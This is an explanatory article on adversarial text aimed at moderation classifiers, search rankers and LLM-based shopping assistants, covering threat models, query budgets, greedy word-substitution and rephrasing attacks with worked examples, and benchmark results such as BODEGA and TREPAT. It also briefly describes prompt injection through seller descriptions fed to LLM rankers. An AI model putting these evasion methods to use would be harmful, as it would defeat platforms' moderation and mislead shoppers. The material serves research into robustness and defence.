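# Manipulation of AI ranking and moderation systems through adversarial text

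## How automated systems score text, and where outsiders can write it

Social networks, search engines and online shops use machine-learning models to decide which posts, advertisements and reviews may appear, and which products and pages people see first. The models rely largely on text, which comes mostly from outsiders such as users, advertisers, merchants and reviewers. Many of them stand to gain from a favorable decision. A merchant whose listing climbs from tenth place to first can expect more sales, and an advertiser whose advertisement never runs gets nothing for it. Some alter their text so that the model misjudges it.

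Adversarial text is text that an attacker writes or alters to make a model, called the target model, give an output that the platform would not want for that content. The platform is the organisation that runs the model and sets its rules.

### From text to decision

A moderation classifier gives each piece of content a score, roughly an estimate of how likely it is to break a rule. The platform compares the score with a threshold. Suppose a shop's classifier for fake reviews gives a review 0.83 and the threshold is 0.80. The shop then blocks the review or passes it to a human checker. At 0.79, the shop would have published it. The decision affects the person who wrote the text, so that person has both a motive to influence the score and control over the wording.

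Lowering the threshold stops more violations but also raises the false-positive rate, the share of honest texts that the classifier wrongly flags. A platform therefore cannot defend itself simply by blocking every text that looks slightly odd.

Google screens advertisements with the help of tools built on its Gemini language models. According to its April 2026 post *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, its systems caught over 99% of rule-breaking advertisements in 2025 before they ran. That is Google's own figure, and it can't account for violations that went unnoticed. The systems also consider more than the wording, such as the age of the account and patterns across a campaign. Google sometimes makes the opposite error and suspends advertisers who broke no rules, but its *Ads Safety Report* for the same year puts the fall in such suspensions at 80%. Meta has begun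 testing tools built on large language models to sift posts and enforce its rules, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In a statement that RTÉ quoted that year, Meta said people would still review some content, while the new systems would take on areas such as scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

Search engines, by contrast, have to rank documents. A relevance model scores each document against the user's query, separately from the others, and the engine then sorts the documents by score. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, study two common designs. A dense retriever converts the query and each passage into embeddings (vectors of numbers) and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A pointwise reranker then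 processes each retrieved passage together with the query and predicts how relevant the passage is.

In search, the searcher writes the query and the site owner or merchant writes the document. If three kettles score 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58, the seller of the third needs to gain a little over 0.13 to come first. Rivals' wording changes the score to beat but not that seller's own score. This makes a ranking failure easy to define. Tamber and colleagues count an attack as successful when an irrelevant text outscores a relevant one.

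An LLM ranker is a large language model that reads a list of candidates together and returns them in order. The output may be a list of ten products or a recommendation of one. The input is a single text containing the user's request, the platform's instructions and the descriptions of all the competing items. Because this text combines sellers' words with instructions, it is open to prompt injection, in which the model treats part of a description as an instruction.

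Shopping assistants feed much the same mixture to language models. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, a help page, lists what ChatGPT considers when it picks products: the user's query and context, structured data such as prices and product descriptions, other third-party content, the model's own earlier answers, and OpenAI's policies. The model therefore receives text written by merchants and reviewers. Once the user selects a product, ChatGPT ranks the merchants who sell it by factors such as availability, price, quality, and whether the merchant is the maker or primary seller. The page doesn't explain how ChatGPT combines these inputs, so it is unclear how closely ChatGPT resembles the LLM rankers that researchers build.

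### What counts as adversarial

Academic definitions of an adversarial example tend to compare an original text with an altered copy. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021), a survey of attacks that change individual words or characters, defines it as an altered copy on which the model fails in a way the attacker chose in advance, although the model handles the original correctly. In one example, a program translated "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly into German, but when the attackers changed 100 to 102, the German sentence gave the temperature as 22°C, as they had intended. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly describes a modified sample that makes a deployed model misbehave.

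The wider definition above is necessary for commerce because a merchant can write a listing from scratch with the ranker in mind, leaving no original to compare it with. The test is whether the operator would want the ranker's output for that content.

This test excludes ordinary persuasion. A copywriter who calls a kettle "the last one you will ever buy" is trying to persuade the shopper. If the platform's rules allow such boasts and the classifier passes the advertisement, the classifier has made no mistake. The test also excludes honest optimisation. A merchant who adds the kettle's capacity and wattage because shoppers search for them may well raise the listing's relevance score, which is what the platform wants. OpenAI, for example, invites merchants to apply to send it product data directly so that ChatGPT has current information.

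It is sometimes unclear whether a text is manipulative. A merchant whose listing is entirely true might repeat one claim five times, believing that repetition raises the score. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on what the platform permits. Much of generative engine optimization (GEO), the editing of content so that AI search engines and assistants show or recommend it more, is similarly hard to classify.

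Vassilev and colleagues use "poisoning" only for interference with a model during training, whereas adversarial text acts on a model already in use. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes a poisoning attack on a spam filter. It assumes that an organisation regularly retrains its filter on incoming mail, and that the attacker can send mail that ends up in the training data labelled as spam. If those messages are full of ordinary words, the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless, but the attack messages were very long. In one version of the attack, when they made up 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words and symbols as the whole original collection.

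In one commercial scenario, a contractor sends messages containing the names of rival companies and their products, so that the filter later blocks the rivals' bids. A well-informed attacker could keep the chosen message out of the inbox 90% of the time. A single message can also get past the filter and then change it when it is retrained the next week.

### The four parts of an attack

Researchers have published dozens of attacks on text models, many of which differ in only one detail. Roth and colleagues therefore compare the attacks' components, using a scheme that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2020. In this scheme, an attack is a search for a text that meets a goal without breaking a set of constraints. The goal function specifies what counts as success. The transformations are the changes the attacker may make, such as replacing, inserting or deleting a word. The search method determines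 which changes the attacker tries and in what order. The constraints rule out useless results, such as a text that has lost its original meaning.

A toy spam filter illustrates all four. It compares how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose that "cheap" is four times as common in spam, "watches" is eight times as common, and spam and legitimate mail arrive in equal amounts. If the filter treats words as independent, the message "cheap watches" has odds of 4 × 8, or 32 to 1, of being spam. The filter blocks anything above 20 to 1.

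The spammer's goal is to lower the odds that the message is spam to 20 to 1 or below. The permitted transformation is adding a word, and the search method is to try candidate words one at a time and keep whichever lowers the odds most. The constraints are that the message may grow by no more than two words and must still offer cheap watches. If "meeting" is half as common in spam as in legitimate mail, adding it halves the odds to 16 to 1, and the message gets through.

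Real attacks use more elaborate versions of each part. An attacker who wants to replace words can get substitutes from a thesaurus or from a language model that proposes words to fit the context. The search might start with the words that most influence the score, or keep several promising versions going at once. An attacker who has the model's weights (white-box access) can calculate which changes look promising, while one with black-box access can only submit texts and look at the outputs. Tamber and colleagues allowed up to 512 rounds of edits and found that models could seem misleadingly robust in tests that gave the attacker less room to search.

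The constraints on how an attack may change a text deserve the most scrutiny in any reported success rate, because loosening them raises the rate but makes the altered text worse. A program usually checks whether the constraints are met, for example by measuring how similar the altered text is to the original. Roth and colleagues judged in 2021 that such measures were not yet close to human judgement, so a high success rate may include texts that no customer would take seriously.

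### Origins in spam filtering

Spammers were doing this before researchers had a theory for it. Early statistical filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up the suspicious ones with punctuation. The filters' designers adapted, and then the spammers did too. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this contest as a formal game and lists web search and comparison shopping among the other areas with similar contests.

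The game has two players, Classifier and Adversary. Classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones. Adversary gains when a malicious message passes, and loses something for each feature of the message that it changes. For every blocked message, Adversary looks for the changes that would bring the score below the threshold with the smallest loss. It makes them only if that loss, $W$, is less than the gain from getting the message through, $\Delta U$. Otherwise it sends the message unchanged. The loss includes damage to the sales pitch, since a spammer has no use for a message that no longer helps sell the product.

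Classifier can work out these moves and adjust. In experiments on spam, a filter designed to anticipate such editing did far better than a standard one, but the experiments assumed that both players knew all of each other's costs and gains, and that Adversary also knew the filter's probabilities. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that real players would have only rough guesses, and they concentrated on a game in which each side moves once.

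In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that perfect knowledge of the filter was unrealistic, and asked how an attacker could learn enough about it by experiment. The same year, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they measured how much spammers could hurt a filter's performance with the simple trick of adding words typical of legitimate mail. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set the thresholds so that each filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate mail. Both filters gave each word a weight, added up the weights and compared the total with a threshold, like the toy filter but with logarithms in place of the odds.

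An attacker without any feedback from the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer. An attacker who could learn from test messages could do it with 30. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them. The more accurate of the two filters missed 31% less spam but was not necessarily safer from attack, because it relied on some very strong "good" words, each of which could make a message look much less like spam. Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining helped, but they called those results preliminary.

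These numbers come from 2004 and describe filters that ignored word order, so they aren't usable estimates for a current moderation system, which may use a language model and also look at the sender's account. The trade-off that Dalvi and colleagues described has held up better: people alter text when they expect to gain more than they lose by doing so, and the altered text must still serve its purpose.

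### Where outsiders can write

A spammer controlled one message, but outsiders can write in several places on a modern platform, including pages they don't own. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a feature that researches products across the internet and writes a buying guide, so a page can influence the guide even if its owner never sent it to OpenAI. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "resource control" for an attacker's power over outside material that a model draws on while in use.

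Reviews are the clearest case. ChatGPT may show summaries of reviews from public websites, which OpenAI does not verify. It may also label a product "Budget-friendly" because reviewers often mention good value, even if the product is not the cheapest. A reviewer can therefore help raise an item in a ranking or lower a rival's. ChatGPT may also replace a product's title and description with simpler versions, so a merchant's original wording can reach the model without reaching the shopper. Clumsy wording in the listing then need not put customers off, which reduces an old drawback of spam.

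| Entry point | Who controls the wording | Systems that process it | What the output controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own post or advertisement | The poster or advertiser, completely | Moderation classifier, sometimes built on a language model | Whether the content appears, goes to a human checker or stays blocked |
| Own product listing or web page | The merchant or site owner, completely | Relevance model; LLM ranker or shopping assistant | Position in search results; whether the assistant recommends the item |
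| Review or comment on someone else's page | A customer, a rival or another outsider, who writes one text among many | Moderation classifier; afterwards a relevance model or language model that uses the page | Whether the review appears; how an assistant describes or ranks the product |

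## What researchers assume an attacker knows, wants and can change

Researchers record their assumptions about an attacker in a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, budget and permitted changes. For example, a merchant may control every word of a listing without knowing which words would move it up. The merchant could test thousands of versions overnight with a copy of the ranking model, but would have to guess if they could see only the day's search results. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with AI systems that predict and plan, says that an attack claim is meaningful only under an explicit threat model.

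Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, separate targeted attacks, which aim for one particular error, from untargeted attacks, for which any error will do. A seller who wants a kettle ranked first has a targeted goal. A seller who wants a listing out of the "prohibited goods" category has an untargeted one, because any other category will do. Attackers also differ in whether they need one specific text to succeed. A spammer can send a hundred versions of an advertisement and accept 95 failures, but somebody who wants to post one exact message needs that message to get through.

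### Levels of access

An attacker who has the target model's weights can compute gradients. A gradient shows, for every word at once, how the score would change if the numbers representing that word changed slightly. An attacker can replace "kettle" with "teapot" but can't use a word partway between them, so they use the gradient to shortlist promising replacements, then run the model on the shortlist and keep the best. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applied this kind of search, called GCG, to a malware detector. Trying more candidates at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already identified the places that mattered.

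Anyone can get the weights if a platform runs a freely downloadable model unchanged. Attackers can learn nearly as much from software that runs on customers' machines. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) describes how attackers could take apart the antivirus product Cylance, find the strings it treated as signs of a harmless program, and insert them into malicious files. Lowd and Meek's good-word attack on spam filters worked the same way. Models that platforms keep on their own servers are harder to inspect, and *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems for that reason.

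An attacker who sees a model's scores but not its weights can't compute gradients, so they have to test edits to learn which words matter. They can delete one word from a 50-word listing and compare the new score with the old to see how much that word contributed. Testing every word this way takes 51 queries, including one for the original. The attacker can then look for substitutes for the most influential words. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), a comparison of such searches, gives one common objective as $1 - f(x)_l$, where $f(x)_l$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label $l$. If an edit lowers the model's probability that a review is fake from 0.95 to 0.90, the shop still blocks the review, but the attacker knows that the edit helped.

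Some services openly return a confidence score with each label, while others expose this information by accident. Raff and colleagues describe an attack on Proofpoint's spam filter that built a copycat model from metadata the filter wrote into emails.

Most people who post or advertise see only the system's decision, not its score. If the threshold is 0.80, a fall from 0.95 to 0.81 looks to them like no change. An attacker with only this feedback can start from a text that already passes and gradually change it towards the wanted wording, checking at each step that it still passes. Search results reveal slightly more. A seller whose kettle ranks third can see when it overtakes the second, but not by how much. In a talk urging researchers to attack real systems, the security researcher Carlini (2021) said that someone attacking a content filter has a limited number of queries and doesn't know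 the model or how the input is processed before reaching it.

An attacker who can't test anything on the target can train or download a surrogate model, optimise the text on that with full gradients, and submit the result once in the hope that it transfers. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* considers this the most realistic kind of attack, because the attacker touches the target only to deliver the text. It works less reliably than white-box attack, however. Raff and colleagues cite a test under realistic conditions in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, against 100% with full access. The attacker can also do without a model and guess, like the spammers who added ordinary words without any feedback. (For product rankings, a later section reports a measured comparison of access levels from GEO-Bench.)

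Papers use the terms "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" inconsistently. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, collected contradictory definitions. A white-box attacker knows the training data in one paper but not in another, while a third paper uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows nearly everything except the training data. Some black-box attackers have ready-made local models for the same task, while others may not even have the data to build one. Readers therefore have to check what the attacker in each paper actually had. According to *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022), real attackers probably have partial knowledge.

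### Query budgets

A black-box attack that needs 5,000 queries won't work against a platform that closes the account after the tenth. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work on AI in industry how many queries outsiders could send to their systems. They compared the answers with the minimum number of queries each of 11 published black-box attacks needed.

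| Queries | Published attacks that need this many | Respondents whose systems allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 2 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 0 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | 19.1% |

Systems tended to allow either unlimited queries or none, and few set a limit near the intermediate number that most of the attacks needed. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would still fit within the limits of about 24% of the systems, including those that allow unlimited queries.

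Counting queries also leaves out the attacker's time. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* describes a contest in which teams altered the code of ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked in a browser. Submitting each page once to each detector took 70 queries, and ties went to the team that had used fewer. The winners used 320 queries and the third-place team used 608. Apruzzese and colleagues found from the record that the third-place team had been the first to submit its solution and the winners the last. Both teams had relied only on what they knew about phishing. The winners' attack took fewer queries, but a scammer paying wages might have preferred the third-place team's because it was ready sooner.

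An attacker may get only one query. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social network might ban someone the first time they try to upload a prohibited image.

### Limits on the edits

Researchers constrain how an attacker can edit a text because almost any classifier will pass a blank page. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes the four kinds of constraint that Morris and colleagues identify. The edits must keep the meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, leave enough overlap with the original characters, and arouse no suspicion.

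To check meaning, programs usually turn both texts into embeddings with a sentence encoder and compare them as a dense retriever would, by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences against word substitution, sets the minimum at 0.84. Another measure, BERTScore, compares the individual words of the two texts in their contexts. *Don't Search for a Search Method* required a BERTScore of at least 0.9, and a similarity of at least 0.9 between each new word and the word it replaced. These thresholds don't guarantee that the meaning survives. "This kettle switches itself off" and "This kettle never switches itself off" share nearly all their words, and an encoder may well place them close together.

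To check grammar, *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) used the language model GPT-2 to measure how well a replacement word fit its context. The paper rejected any replacement whose log-probability was at least 2 lower than the original word's. If the logarithms are natural, this excludes words that are at least 7.4 times less likely than the original in that position.

Overlap between the original and altered text is easier to measure. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, so "grey" and "gray" are 1 apart. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) notes that a limit on this distance suits an attacker who is willing to introduce misspellings. Other researchers limit the percentage of words that change.

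Whether an altered text looks suspicious depends on what its readers expect. A sentence that would seem normal in a small child's homework could look very odd in an academic paper, and a Shakespearean synonym can give away an edit to a modern text even if it preserves the meaning and grammar. Researchers therefore need people to judge the results. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls the usual success rate "fundamentally flawed" because it does not show how much meaning the altered texts have lost, and reports a survey in which people rated the texts' quality.

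Often a visible edit wouldn't put readers off, although all this assumes it would. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, and viewers won't mind as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues use this example to argue that researchers restrict attackers too much. They arrange the possible rules by how much freedom the attacker has. The tightest rule requires that no human can detect the change. Looser rules require only that the content survives, that the input looks genuine, or that it carries some payload such as an advertisement, and the loosest allow anything. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need undetectable changes and found no compelling case.

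A listing that reaches first place but reads like gibberish will sell little. Yuan, Hao and colleagues raise the same issue for phishing in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, where a page that gets past the detector must still deceive a person. In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, a merchant has a payload to deliver, so the listing can differ noticeably from an earlier version but must still persuade a buyer. This constraint is looser where a shopping assistant rewrites the listing.

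Obvious manipulation can also attract the attention the attacker wanted to avoid. Raff and colleagues give the example of a printed patch, worn on a hat, that defeats face recognition but looks suspicious to any guard.

### Whether real attackers fit the assumptions

Gilmer and colleagues criticised research on defences more broadly, most of it concerned with images. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random example and may change it by no more than a small, fixed amount. Many of these papers claimed to improve security, but Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that used these rules to secure a real system. In one popular scenario, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to confuse self-driving cars, but a vandal could simply knock the sign over. An attacker could also keep submitting unaltered examples until the model got one wrong, which is easier if a defence lowers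 the model's ordinary accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues explicitly exempted some earlier work on spam, which had given realistic reasons for the limits it set.

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence of sophisticated real-world attacks in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. A security company then gave them data from its working phishing detector. In July 2022, about 9,000 samples had scores so close to the decision boundary that experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found easy techniques that had been known for decades.

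This is decent evidence that crude methods still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses better ones, because an altered page that was confidently classified as legitimate would never have entered the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients, but say they can't yet prove it.

An attacker trying to get spam past Facebook has to beat far more than one model. The detection system has four layers, all of which mix machine learning with other methods. The outer layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries. Deep learning helps most in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also responds after a delay, so spammers may not know what gave them away. Academic papers, by contrast, focused mostly on deep learning. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt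 with adversarial machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

Grosse and colleagues asked about access in an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions that ran from April to July 2023. Only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. The share rose to 34.6% when outsiders only had to be able to submit inputs. The researchers concluded that all six kinds of attack they examined were possible in practice, but that papers tended to assume attackers had too much access.

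Those percentages probably understate how exposed a marketplace or social network is. Many respondents worked in fields such as healthcare, cybersecurity and car manufacturing, where a system may have no reason to accept input from strangers, whereas a review site can't operate without it. The researchers also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey provides little evidence about LLM rankers.

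Raff and colleagues ask whether a defence is worth its price. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy that a more robust model gives up. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. The ordinary model then errs on a share $(1-p)(1-A)+p$ of inputs and the robust one on $1-A+z$. If all errors cost the same, the two break even at

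$$z = pA.$$

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Training it can also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust training and suggest cheaper measures, such as barriers to signing up, random audits, and regular retraining so that attacks stop working sooner.

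The advice depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack does as much damage as an ordinary mistake. If it does ten times as much, the robust model in the same example can lose up to 8.7 points and still be worthwhile. Raff and colleagues accept that the damage can differ by orders of magnitude, and that models facing potentially hostile customers attract more attacks. They also use their own judgement to rate threats to an average company. They rate white-box evasion as impractical, but evasion with partial knowledge or only black-box access as realistic, and these are the kinds a merchant could attempt.

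### The case for studying the worst case

Researchers have good reason to give the attacker every advantage in a test, because someone with the model's weights can do anything that someone without them can. If the best possible search with full access finds no edit that works, less well-equipped attackers who make the same kinds of edit won't find one either. The result would also hold if the weights leaked or attackers acquired better tools. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that a defence must withstand attacks that nobody has developed yet. It examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year and got round seven of them. Those seven had mostly made the model's gradients useless to the attacker without removing the model's errors.

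In practice, nobody can be sure that their search for an attack was the best possible. According to Gilmer and colleagues, if a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker, that suggests the stronger attacker's search got stuck. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which compares attack implementations to find those that best expose a model's true worst case.

Even a perfect search for attacks covers only the edits that the test allows. Gilmer and colleagues tested a leading defence for handwritten digit recognition that other researchers had failed to break under its own rules. When they altered the background of each image without limit but kept the digit legible, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a randomly oriented line across the image also worked well, needed no access to the model's weights, and took a median of six queries to cause an error.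 Similarly, a moderation classifier could withstand every swap of single words but let through a post that someone has completely rewritten. The objection that real attackers have more freedom is therefore a stronger criticism of worst-case research than the objection that they know less.

Ian Goodfellow, Gilmer's co-author, disagreed with his colleagues about how much ordinary test accuracy matters to security. He argued that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, because an attacker can reuse such errors.

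The dispute has continued, and the answer depends partly on the system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) accepts the criticism for network intrusion detectors, which don't take queries from outsiders. It considers the most practical threat to be simple changes made without any knowledge of the model. The production malware study takes the other side, suggesting that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by choosing candidates at random and keeping the best. This assumption about attackers isn't based on an observed case, but it fits a platform that lets people submit text repeatedly and see the results.

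Language models have made defences harder to test. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) argues that researchers had made only slow progress on small input edits that fool ordinary classifiers when they moved on to problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. Earlier researchers broke more than 50 defences published at leading conferences by tailoring attacks to them. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) doubts that this will happen again with language models, because the models cost so much to run and current attacks are so inefficient that many researchers can't afford independent tests. A defence for an LLM ranker could therefore keep a good reputation for years because nobody has funded a proper test of it.

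## Rewording a post so that a moderation classifier passes it

An attacker who can see a moderation classifier's score, but not its weights, usually rewords a post by greedy word-importance search. The attacker ranks the words by how far the score falls when each is removed. Starting with the most important word, the attacker tries several replacements, keeps the one that lowers the score most, and moves to the next word until the score drops below the threshold. The search is greedy because it takes the best change at each step and never undoes one.

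### A worked example

An invented spam filter makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It adds up a weight for each word and a fixed starting value, the bias, of −2.0. It then turns the total $z$ into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The weights are 1.2 for "free", 1.5 for "prize", 0.6 for "claim" and 0.2 for "now". For the message "claim free prize now", $z = -2.0 + 0.6 + 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.5$, which gives a score of 0.82. The filter blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more. Removing each word in turn gives these results:

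| Word removed | $z$ | Score | Fall from 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| free | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| claim | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| now | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.03 |

The attacker never learns the weights but can use the scores to rank the words correctly. Replacing "prize" with a word of weight 0.3 lowers the score to 0.57, so the filter still blocks the message. Then replacing "free" with a word of weight 0.1 lowers the score to 0.31, and the message passes with "claim" and "now" unchanged.

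This took seven queries: one for the original, four for the removals and two for the replacements. An attacker who didn't know which replacements would work might test five for each of the two words, for a total of 15 queries. In general, a search through $n$ words that tests $k$ replacements for each of $m$ words needs $1 + n + km$ queries. For a 700-word article, the attacker needs 701 queries before testing any replacements.

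Each word in this filter adds the same amount to $z$ whatever words are next to it, so the order from the removals is exactly right. A neural network is harder to attack in this respect, because a word's effect depends on the words around it and the order is only a guide.

### Letters, words and sentences

Attackers can edit single characters, replace words or rephrase whole sentences, and each affects a classifier differently. A neural classifier first splits text into tokens, often one for a common word but several for an unfamiliar string. A reader easily recognizes "ketlte" as "kettle", but the classifier may receive two or three fragments that it never learned to connect with kettles.

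Replacing a word with a synonym introduces no misspellings and exploits gaps in the training data. A fake-review classifier trained on thousands of examples containing "amazing" may have had only a few containing "splendid". Rephrasing also changes the word order and tone. It works on classifiers that learned to rely on surface cues, such as formality, because those cues happened to correlate with rule-breaking in the training data.

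Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, compared the three kinds of edit with a benchmark called BODEGA. It covers four misinformation tasks: recognising articles from hyperpartisan news outlets, sentences that use propaganda techniques, claims that the accompanying evidence refutes, and Twitter threads that start with a rumour. They tested eight attacks, on about 400 texts per task, against a small neural network, the 2018 language model BERT, and two sizes of Google's newer Gemma. The attacker had access to the classifier's score, its training data and a general description of its design, but not its weights.

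For each text, BODEGA multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}$$

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's decision changed and 0 if it didn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to estimate how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity is 1 minus the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer text. These three values are multiplied, so an edit that changes the decision with a semantic similarity of 0.7 and a character similarity of 0.95 scores about 0.67, and any edit that fails scores 0. An attack's result is its average score over all the texts.

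The table compares one attack of each kind. It gives the share of decisions that each attack changed, averaged over the four classifiers, with the BODEGA score in brackets.

| Attack | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 33% (0.25) | 26% (0.20) | 31% (0.26) | 19% (0.13) |
| BERT-ATTACK (words) | 90% (0.56) | 72% (0.46) | 83% (0.57) | 62% (0.25) |
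| SCPN (whole sentences) | 82% (0.00) | 54% (0.11) | 66% (0.07) | 41% (0.01) |

DeepWordBug altered under 1% of the characters in a news article but usually failed to change the decision. BERT-ATTACK, a greedy search that uses BERT to propose words that fit the context, did far better. SCPN, a paraphrasing program from 2018, also changed the decision often, but by producing text that had little in common with the original. It tried about a dozen paraphrases of each text without using the classifier's score, so its poor results are a weak guide to what a modern language model can do.

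These success rates are misleading for someone trying to get a post published, because they count any change in the classifier's decision, including when an attack made a reliable article look partisan or accidentally corrected the classifier's mistake. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* separately reports results for attacks on only the unreliable texts that the classifier had caught. On those texts, the best attack against BERT scored lower for fact-checking (0.41 instead of 0.53) but higher for rumours (0.39 instead of 0.20). The attacks could also edit the evidence in the fact-checking task and other users' replies in the rumour threads, which someone posting on a social network can only partly influence.

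Larger models were more accurate but no harder to attack. In the same test on fact-checking texts that the classifier had caught, the best attack on the larger Gemma model scored 27% higher than the best attack on BERT. BERT was the hardest of the three pretrained models to attack in every task except hyperpartisan news. Przybyła and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### How far fifty queries go

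BODEGA sets no limit on queries. BERT-ATTACK needed an average of 910 queries for each news article, and an attack that recombined altered texts needed 2,605 for each rumour thread. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) repeated the tests with a limit of 50 queries. They chose 50 because estimates of how many posts social networks let a user make in a day range from 10 to 100.

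The TREPAT attack divides a text into short passages and asks a language model to rephrase each one, which avoids testing every word. A program then compares each rephrasing with the original and splits the differences into separate changes. In one example, the language model rephrased "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" with three changes: "surge in" for "rise of", "has caused" for "is resulting in", and "unease" for "discontent". The attacker can apply any combination of changes, so three changes give seven new sentences, and 30 would give over a billion. TREPAT therefore uses beam search, which keeps the five most promising versions at each stage and tries adding more changes to them.

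The table gives the share of BERT's decisions that each attack changed within 50 queries. The last column is for a simpler version of TREPAT that submits whole rephrasings without breaking them down.

| Task | Average length | BERT-ATTACK | TREPAT, separate changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 words | 34.6% | 38.7% | 56.3% |
| Fact-checking | 41 words | 30.9% | 44.4% | 64.4% |
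| Rumours | 320 words | 5.3% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 words | 0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |

BERT-ATTACK failed on every news article because it used up its queries finding out which words affected the classifier's decision. A version that skipped this step and picked words at random changed 11% of the decisions. Rephrasing the whole text succeeded more often than making separate changes, but usually preserved less of the meaning. In the propaganda task, the rephrased texts had an average semantic similarity to the originals of 0.54, compared with 0.71 for separate changes.

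Przybyła and colleagues also tried six ways of asking for a rephrasing. Asking for a different style generally worked best, with an informal style for news and encyclopaedia text and a formal one for tweets. This would make sense if the classifiers had learned to treat style as evidence of credibility. That explanation is especially plausible for the hyperpartisan news classifier, which could not check facts and could learn only from how the articles were written.

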